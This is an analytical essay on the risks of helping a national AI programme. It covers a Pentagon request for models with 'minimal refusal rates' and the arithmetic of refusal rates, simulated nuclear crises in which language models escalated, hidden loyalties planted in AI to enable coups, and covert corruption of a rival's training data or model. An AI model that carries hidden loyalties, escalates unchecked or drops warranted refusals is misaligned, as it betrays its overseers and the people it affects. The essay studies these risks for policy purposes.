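In the worked example, the engineer gained her country two months. Whether she lowered the risk depended on how much of the gap the rival then closed. Nobody can know that in advance, but two Cold War cases show how governments reacted to a rival, in one case to its apparent strength and in the other to its restraint.

### The missile gap

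The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and American officials soon feared that it would have far more of them than the United States. In February 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after analysts had studied photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union probably had four, while the United States had dozens.

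Kennedy's government still expanded the American force, which passed 1,000 land-based missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union then built about 1,500 of its own by 1972. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

An engineer who joined the American missile programme in 1960 to help her country catch up was in fact widening its lead. About a decade later, the Soviet Union had the huge arsenal she had feared. The American build-up was one reason. Another was that Soviet leaders had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and didn't want to be that weak again. But it's hard to believe they would have built as much against a rival with a few dozen missiles.

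### The Soviet germ weapons programme

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In April 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty banning them. About a year later it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian medicines organisation, to develop new ones. By the higher estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

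The treaty did not provide for inspections. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

A scientist who refused to work on germ weapons in 1970 therefore couldn't count on shrinking the Soviet programme. Nixon may still have been right, because the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so it gave up little, and it avoided the danger of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. A state would give up much more by holding back if the first to build superintelligence really could dominate everyone else.

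Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a build-up is more likely to provoke a rival than restraint is to reassure one. One possible reason is that satellites could count missiles, while nobody outside could see what was in Biopreparat's laboratories, and Soviet scientists didn't believe what they heard about the American ones.

### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed the AI Manhattan Project in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report, which makes 32 recommendations and lists the project first among the ten most important. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which would require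 suppliers to fill its orders first.

The commissioners gave much less evidence on whether China was in the race. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the full report, found that China was investing heavily in AI, including for its armed forces, but with "mixed success". The United States led in models and total computing power, and with its allies it had the advantage in advanced chips. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics replied that the full report, at almost 800 pages, mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it.

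They also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that has never existed. The recommendation defines AGI both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress would have had trouble telling when the project had succeeded.

In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, argued that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. The history of Biopreparat partly supports him, because those agencies missed most of a vast programme for more than fifteen years. But people who feared the missile gap reasoned in the same way, and only better intelligence proved them wrong. A government that follows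 Kuiken's advice will race even when it has no rival, though it will be ready if there is a hidden one.

### What China seems to want

Two years later there is more evidence about China's aims, though most of it comes from Americans who want their government to do more. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported, after a joint investigation of Chinese AI models, that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described a strategy of exporting cheap technology that customers find hard to give up. The leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss and receive help from state funds and subsidised computing power.

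All this describes a government that wants export markets and foreign customers who depend on it. The commission has moved toward a similar view. The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) is titled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", or everything from chips to finished models. That is an enormous industrial ambition, but a country could pursue it without trying to build superintelligence.

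China's policy on chips is probably better evidence of what Beijing expects from AI than anything its officials have written. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a firm that studies the Chinese economy, describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. A government that expected the next two years to be decisive would surely take any chip it could get. Beijing might still believe in superintelligence but expect it later, in which case it would want a supply that Washington can't cut off.

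None of this rules out a secret project. Chinese companies may also be racing even if their government isn't. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes brutal competition among China's AI firms, and a firm there may hurry because of a domestic competitor. An American engineer who slowed down would not relieve that pressure.

### How far behind China is

The House committees also concluded that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind, especially in cyber-attack. Their main example is a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete cyber-attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

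On those dates, the gap in this one skill was about five months, which is close to six. Alarmingly, Zhipu let anyone download its model. An attacker without access to Mythos Preview could get a comparable tool from China before getting one from America and, according to the committees, could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Computing power gives a different picture. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more of it the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, at home or by renting it abroad:

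| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American computing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium's analysts estimate that strict controls will make a very large difference by 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles, and a small one if it does well. They expect something between these two outcomes.

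US export controls may help China do well. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report which found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. This is the best evidence so far that China reacts to American moves in AI. It has reacted by building its own supply chain, which takes years. It might react much faster to a contributor whose work looked like a bid for superintelligence.

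### How a lead leaks away

A rival may be able to steal the engineer's work instead of matching it. Spies inside Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One is by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied this spying. He concludes that key ideas would leak even with security as good as the Manhattan Project's, and that rivals would stay so close behind that the leader would have very little time for safety research. He therefore rejects any plan to leave that research until just before powerful AI arrives.

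American officials now worry about the same thing. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses told a House committee in June 2026 that decades of stolen technology had made Beijing stronger. Others at the hearing warned against broad anti-China measures. Their point is practical as well as moral, because many of the best researchers in American AI are Chinese, and driving them away would shorten the US lead.

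A developer can copy a rival's model without spies by opening thousands of accounts with the rival's chatbot, sending it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. The copy gains much of the original's ability for a fraction of the cost. US investigators, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, found that major Chinese developers had done this to American models through fake accounts and networks that disguised where the requests came from. Knowing that something works also helps rivals, which is one reason Gwern expects a Chinese crash programme to follow an American success.

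Open release gives the work to everyone, including armies. American companies already widely use Chinese open models, so an engineer in Shanghai who improves one also helps American firms.

Ideas and finished models spread by these three routes much more easily than data centres do. A faster training method may give the engineer's country an advantage for only some months. If she helps to build a computing cluster, the advantage lasts longer, although rivals can get chips too. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. A rival can also detect a lead in computing power much more easily, and could bomb the data centres that provide it.

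### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Meta, proposes deterring rivals with threats of sabotage. They think a state that comes close to dominance should expect an attack. They argue that the trailing state's survival is in danger if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and also if the rival keeps control, because the rival can then do as it likes. The trailing state therefore has a reason to wreck the project in both cases.

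Hendrycks and his co-authors describe escalating steps a state could take to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies would first find out where the work is happening. Insiders and hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the model performs worse than expected. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They see no good defence. They argue that nobody can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

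They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other. Each state knows that a bid for dominance would fail, so none makes one. They think states are already in this position, so they reject the commission's Manhattan Project. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a facility and that China wouldn't wait for it to succeed. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to agree on what each step of the ladder means, put large data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot.

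However, a threat deters people only if they know about it and believe it. Hendrycks and colleagues say quiet sabotage has the advantage that the victim may never suspect an attack, because training runs often go wrong anyway. But such a victim will fix the fault and carry on. Sabotage that the victim notices risks war with a nuclear power, a risk governments have been very reluctant to take. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, even though it was overwhelmingly stronger at the time, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

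A rival would probably try to spy on a serious bid for superintelligence and slow it down, but might well not bomb it. Sabotage could cancel the two months the engineer gained. It could also leave a secretly corrupted model, which may be less safe than a late one.

### Does it matter which state leads?

All of this concerns whether help would produce a lasting lead. Some people would accept considerable extra danger to secure such a lead, because they think a world led by the wrong government would itself be a catastrophe.

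The best argument that it matters who leads is Aschenbrenner's, that the leader should be a state that can still correct its mistakes. Some governments learn of their mistakes sooner than others. An American researcher who thinks a system is dangerous can resign and tell a newspaper, at least if the work isn't classified. A Chinese researcher has to persuade her superiors, who may not want to know. After anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for more than a decade. A government that hides its accidents could also hide early signs that it was losing control of an AI.

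People on the other side can think one government is better than the other and still say that the comparison only matters if somebody is in control. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control, he said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Most Americans would probably agree with him, but his answer didn't address loss of control. If nobody could stop an AI, it wouldn't matter to the people it harmed which country it came from.

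Some go further and argue that China's rulers would be quicker to stop a dangerous system, because the Communist Party doesn't tolerate any power it can't control. A little evidence suggests that Beijing will put other goals ahead of speed. It is doing without some American chips, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers want to replace them with AI. But a government that wants control may still fail to keep it, because officials who fear blame have a reason to report that everything is fine.

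A rough calculation shows how the two concerns trade off. Suppose the engineer gives a score of 100 to a world where her country leads and keeps its AI under control, and 0 to a world where nobody is in control. Her work raises her country's chance of leading from 50 to 60 per cent. It also hurries everyone, which lowers the chance that the winner keeps control from 80 to 75 per cent. Whether she should help then depends on the score she gives to a world where the rival leads and keeps control (all these numbers are invented):

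| Score if the rival leads and keeps control | Expected score without her work | Expected score with her work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 |
| 40 | 56 | 57 |
| 70 | 68 | 66 |
| 100 | 80 | 75 |

In the second row, for example, the score with her work is 0.75 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40), or 57. She breaks even when a rival's victory scores 50, so she should help only if she thinks it would be less than half as good as her own country's. If the hurry reduced the chance of keeping control by ten percentage points instead of five, the break-even score would fall to about 17. She should then help only if she thinks living under the rival's lead would be nearly as bad as losing control altogether.

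So it matters which government leads, and somebody with a low enough opinion of the rival can reasonably accept some extra risk to keep it behind. But they need to estimate how hurrying affects the chance of keeping control, and people who make this argument in public seldom give an estimate. Work that makes control more likely without hurrying anybody comes out ahead in every row, and it helps even more if both countries use it. Sharing it may be difficult. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the more complex methods required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing its secrets.

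### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Nearly everyone in this debate argues by analogy with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy.

One of Gibbons's examples is who decides. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and the weapons do their damage within half an hour. With AI, the head of a company decides to release a model, and the harm comes later, when other people use it to attack a power grid or design a disease. Nuclear history has no equivalent, because no government has ever made its bombs available to the public. Gibbons still thinks the comparison is a useful warning about leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch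 first, and she sees similar worries about the heads of AI companies.

Her point weakens the picture of two states racing for one weapon, because a government can lead in AI and still not control what its companies release. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) also objects to the comparison with the nuclear arms race, which humanity survived. He argues in *Against historic normalization* that people choose historical parallels with reassuring endings.

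Hatz lists further differences. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is harder to detect than a missile, private companies do most of the work, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She still finds the history useful, partly for its failures. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. China could see Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence once America has clearly won in much the same way.

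For a contributor, the difference that Gibbons describes is probably the most important one. A physicist at Los Alamos could be sure that the bomb would belong to the government, but an AI engineer may be working for a company that sells to the government, releases models to the public and answers to investors. She can't judge how her country would use a lead until she knows who there would control it.

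## How a programme can turn well-meant help into danger

An engineer's work for her government could raise the risk of catastrophe even if no rival responded to it, and even if she and most of the officials meant well. Officials might hide a danger from the people who could correct their mistakes, or ask for a model with fewer safeguards. Leaders might use AI to get around the people who limit their power. Commanders might rely on AI in a crisis before anyone has tested it properly, and politicians might cite the AI race as a reason to scrap safety rules for everyone.

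### Secrets that outsiders can't check

A researcher who finds something dangerous will usually want to tell her government. Officials then decide who else may know, and if they misjudge the danger, hardly anyone can point out the mistake.

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard to solve without the right key. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

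According to press reports, officials wanted more than discretion. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request to pause, but couldn't establish whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies announced no pause, and in their statement they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

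There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. Anyone who learned them could attack systems whose owners hadn't yet switched to newer encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure but not a slowdown. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories.

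But officials can protect a method and still let independent experts check how serious the danger is. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a different set of findings, about a newer family of codes. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the response, in which an independent group of experts examined the work and announced that it did not break any encryption standard in use. She concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

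The public has no comparable assessment of the weaknesses behind the government's December warning. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies named no affected algorithm. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't tell how serious the threat is.

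The NSA also has mixed motives, because it both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody fixes. According to the Washington Post, it exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many users hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. A researcher who had reported the flaw to the NSA in good faith would have helped to keep it open.

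Secrecy now seems to cover more than encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of this, and many people who worry about AI would be glad that somebody can stop a dangerous release. But if the reasons stay secret, other developers can't look for the same fault in their own models, and nobody can check whether officials stopped the right ones. Members of Congress had already attacked the government's approach as "ad-hoc" in August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was secretly working out safety measures with companies.

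In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's head is also the director of national intelligence and is used to keeping secrets. The reports would do more good if he had to share the lessons with other developers, and if independent experts with security clearances could challenge his staff's conclusions. It would also help if officials had to publish each finding by a deadline or justify keeping it secret for longer. A researcher can ask for these terms when she reports a danger, but she will have little influence over the information afterwards.

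### A version that rarely refuses

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, obtained the document by suing for public records with help from the legal group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

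OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an early draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. In a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no current contract with OpenAI contained the phrase, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026).

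The documents are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, though they don't establish what OpenAI supplied. They fit Hegseth's demand in January for models without usage limits beyond the law.

A request to lower a model's refusal rate can be reasonable. Models do refuse harmless requests, and an army doctor who asks about the symptoms of nerve gas needs an answer. But the refusal rate counts mistaken and correct refusals together. Suppose a model refuses 30 of every 1,000 requests. In 25 cases it has misunderstood something harmless, and in 5 it has been asked to do something it should refuse, such as compiling files on peaceful protesters. Fixing only the misunderstandings cuts the rate from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An engineer can meet the target better by removing refusals altogether, which cuts the rate to zero but means the model also complies with the 5 requests it should refuse.

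A helpful engineer can end up doing harm by removing the refusals that officers complain about. Each change looks sensible, but after a year the soldiers are using a model very different from the one her company's safety team approved. A better contract would count wrongful refusals separately, list the refusals that the customer may not remove, and require new safety tests on the customer's own version. It would also help if someone outside the sales team had to approve each change.

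### Power without people who can refuse

A model that seldom refuses is most dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to seize power, because most coups depend on people who might refuse to help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

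Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a few people seize power without the human support a coup normally needs. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the state until the coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents' weapons and persuade wavering allies.

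Even a programme that leaves some people in place could remove much of the protection that people provide against a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, and a single refusal would stop it. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other 5 all obey is about 59 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the officers decide independently, whereas real officers watch what their colleagues do.

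People who build AI for a government may make a coup easier without intending to. An engineer who automates an army's supply orders saves money and staff, but nobody asks whether the clerks she replaces would have refused to supply an illegal operation. An alignment researcher who makes AI follow its operator's instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to an operator planning a coup.

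Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so this argument rests on how past coups worked and on what AI may soon be able to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian power grabs among the failures that an American national AI project would have to avoid.

Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through every agency. They would let independent experts inspect systems for such loyalties, and give other branches of government access to comparable AI. They also want systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. That is hard to reconcile with demanding that systems refuse as little as possible.

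Some people who worry about loss of control may dislike this last idea, because an AI that judges its orders is harder to command. But an AI can decline a task without resisting when people try to switch it off, and a programme should test for both behaviours.

### Faster than anyone can test it

Military AI can also cause a disaster even when everyone obeys the law. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how quickly a contribution can move from experiment to use. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The armed forces now run tools based on those prototypes on classified networks.

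Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which limits the time for testing. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, she would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 1,000 a day for a month. A computer can easily run that many short questions, but nobody can run 1,000 realistic exercises a day with tired officers, false radar readings and an enemy trying to fool the system.

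There are also fewer people to do the testing. MIT Technology Review reported that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 staff to about 45 in May 2025.

*AI Arms and Influence*, a February 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, shows what hurried testing might miss. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, over 329 turns in total. The models could choose actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They announced their intentions separately from their actions, so they could bluff, and they wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

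At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller one intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave an opponent what it wanted, however badly it was losing, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than retreat. GPT-5.2 tended to be restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

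The study doesn't show that AI is about to start a nuclear war. The models may have treated the crisis as fiction, no people played the same games for comparison, and developers have since released much stronger models. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The result about deadlines is worrying all the same, because a quick evaluation could easily miss it. A tester who tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a time limit would have called it cautious. In a real crisis, an adviser's staff might ask a model to summarise the enemy's intentions with 20 minutes left. The president would still make the decision, but based on the model's summary.

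A contributor can reduce this danger by stating which uses she has tested a system for and that she hasn't tested it for others. That protects people only if someone has to read her statement before the system is deployed and can delay the deployment. As described earlier, better reliability can also lead commanders to use a system more. For the gravest decisions, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, keeping today's models out altogether would be safer.

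### The race as a reason to drop the rules

The first four dangers arise inside a programme, while the fifth affects companies and laboratories that have no part in it. Once politicians describe AI as a race, they can treat any safety rule as an advantage for the rival.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, finds this belief in both the United States and China. His American examples include a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that America would lose the race without it, but the ban never became law. Companies have used the same language. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist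 Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

A contributor strengthens this argument when she justifies her work by saying her country must beat China. She may only want a bigger laboratory, but a lobbyist can quote her to oppose a law on safety testing.

Abiri thinks the case for sacrificing regulation rests on three false assumptions. The first is that deregulation produces a lasting lead, but he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow developers down considerably. He argues that clear rules can help companies, since uncertainty about liability discourages investment. The third is that the extra speed makes the country safer overall, but he expects deregulation to make propaganda, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely.

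His case on the second assumption seems the strongest of the three. Much of the research he cites is on environmental rules, and one review of it found generally small effects on competitiveness. The effects of AI rules could differ, but Scott Alexander's rough estimate that safety laws would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model also suggests a small effect. The evidence on the first assumption is weaker, because a country can lose most of its advantage in models and still have a large advantage in computing power.

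The speed at which AI spreads is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If a dangerous ability reaches other countries within months, one country's rules won't keep it out of the wrong hands for long. They can still delay misuse and prevent accidents at home, but his argument is much stronger for rules that several countries share.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order requiring developers of large models to give the government their safety test results. By late 2026, if VandeHei is right, the same administration was examining unreleased models and blocking some of them in secret. Officials had evidently found they needed some oversight of these models. But a secret check has no published standard, so companies can't prepare for it and voters can't judge it.

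Contributors can make this harder by insisting on an estimate whenever someone claims that a rule would lose the race. If a country is eight months ahead and a rule delays one release by a month, the rule uses up at most an eighth of the lead, though repeated delays could add up to more. With an estimate, legislators can weigh a specific delay against a specific benefit, which is a better basis for a decision than whether they want to win the race.

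### Would one government project be safer than competing companies?

All five dangers come from government involvement, but a race between private companies is dangerous too, so some people think the government should take over the most advanced work and run it as a single project.

One reason for a single national project is security. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their models. Another reason is that a single project would have no domestic competitor to beat. The government could also order it to stop, whereas a company that stops alone may simply lose its customers.

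Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare an American national project with lightly regulated private development:

| Danger | National project | Private development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse by outsiders | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting bad government or values | High | Medium |

The ratings are their judgements, and they think both options are unacceptably dangerous because they want countries to agree on a halt. Still, the pattern is plausible. A government can keep a model away from terrorists more easily than competing companies can, but its project would frighten rivals more and give fewer people more power. Centralising the work leaves the danger of losing control of AI about the same.

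The argument about fewer competitors needs some care as well, because a national project doesn't remove the foreign ones. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese company are racing. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* for teams that all know one another's capabilities, with µ, the maximum capability, at 0.5 and full enmity, the average risk with four teams is 90 per cent. If the American companies merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 83 per cent. But the four companies might have been less hostile to one another than two governments would be. With four teams and enmity at 0.6, the same formula gives 1 − 0.5/(0.6 × 5), which is also 83 per cent, so if the merger raises enmity from 0.6 to 1, it achieves nothing. (The formula leaves out the advantage that the Americans might gain by pooling their staff and chips.)

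Much would therefore depend on how the government ran the project. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the researcher Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance. She proposes seven features that would make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one.

She gives the most detail on a system for getting bad news to the top. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every three months, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. They would also report each time the project's effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grew by a set amount. A smaller amount would mean more frequent reports. In 2025 OpenAI's policy was to test after every doubling, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase.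 A sixteenfold increase would therefore trigger four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders have time to think. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time an urgent warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

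Under one proposal, staff who think the project has become too dangerous would have a formal way to dissent. Somebody else would present their case so that they could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just file it. Joseph Rotblat had no such process at Los Alamos, where he had to leave under a cover story. The proposal would also possibly protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely, a lower standard than the "substantial and specific danger" that one current law requires.

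Her second and third features concern who can stop the work. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the work would need a safety case to continue past set checkpoints. A board of technical experts would have to approve steps such as training a new model, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

The remaining four features are:

- **Audits and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors would check how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
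- **A geopolitics division.** Its staff would follow rivals' progress and prepare for a stolen model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **A verification project.** Engineers would develop ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much authority AI systems could have when they do the research themselves, and people would supervise them more closely as the work sped up.

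The dissent channel and the auditors would partly make up for the outside critics whom secrecy excludes, and the checkpoints would slow down an untested deployment. The contingency plans for a seizure of power look weaker, because the division that writes them can't do much to stop one if it answers to the people who might attempt it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

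The board is probably the most important feature and the hardest to get. A president who believes speed wins would have little reason to ask Congress for a body that can overrule him, and might try to dismiss its members if they overruled him. The government would have the most reason to accept the board before the project began, while it was still trying to persuade good researchers to join.

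## Whether refusing changes anything

A researcher can bargain for safeguards like these only if the government would find her hard to replace. If somebody equally good would take her place next week, her refusal has almost no effect on the programme. Replaceability is how much of a contribution others would supply if one person or firm withheld it, and how quickly and how well they would do so. Most people who argue about it have little evidence, because governments rarely publish what happened after someone turned them down. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an exception, since it led to two court cases and a long public record.

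### Two exceptions and a deadline

Anthropic looked hard to replace. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that Anthropic was the only one of the original chatbot suppliers whose models were also part of the Pentagon's classified work.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions. The company kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language.

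A promise to obey the law would not have resolved Anthropic's objection to surveillance because, as Amodei pointed out, the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a profile of every person in the country.

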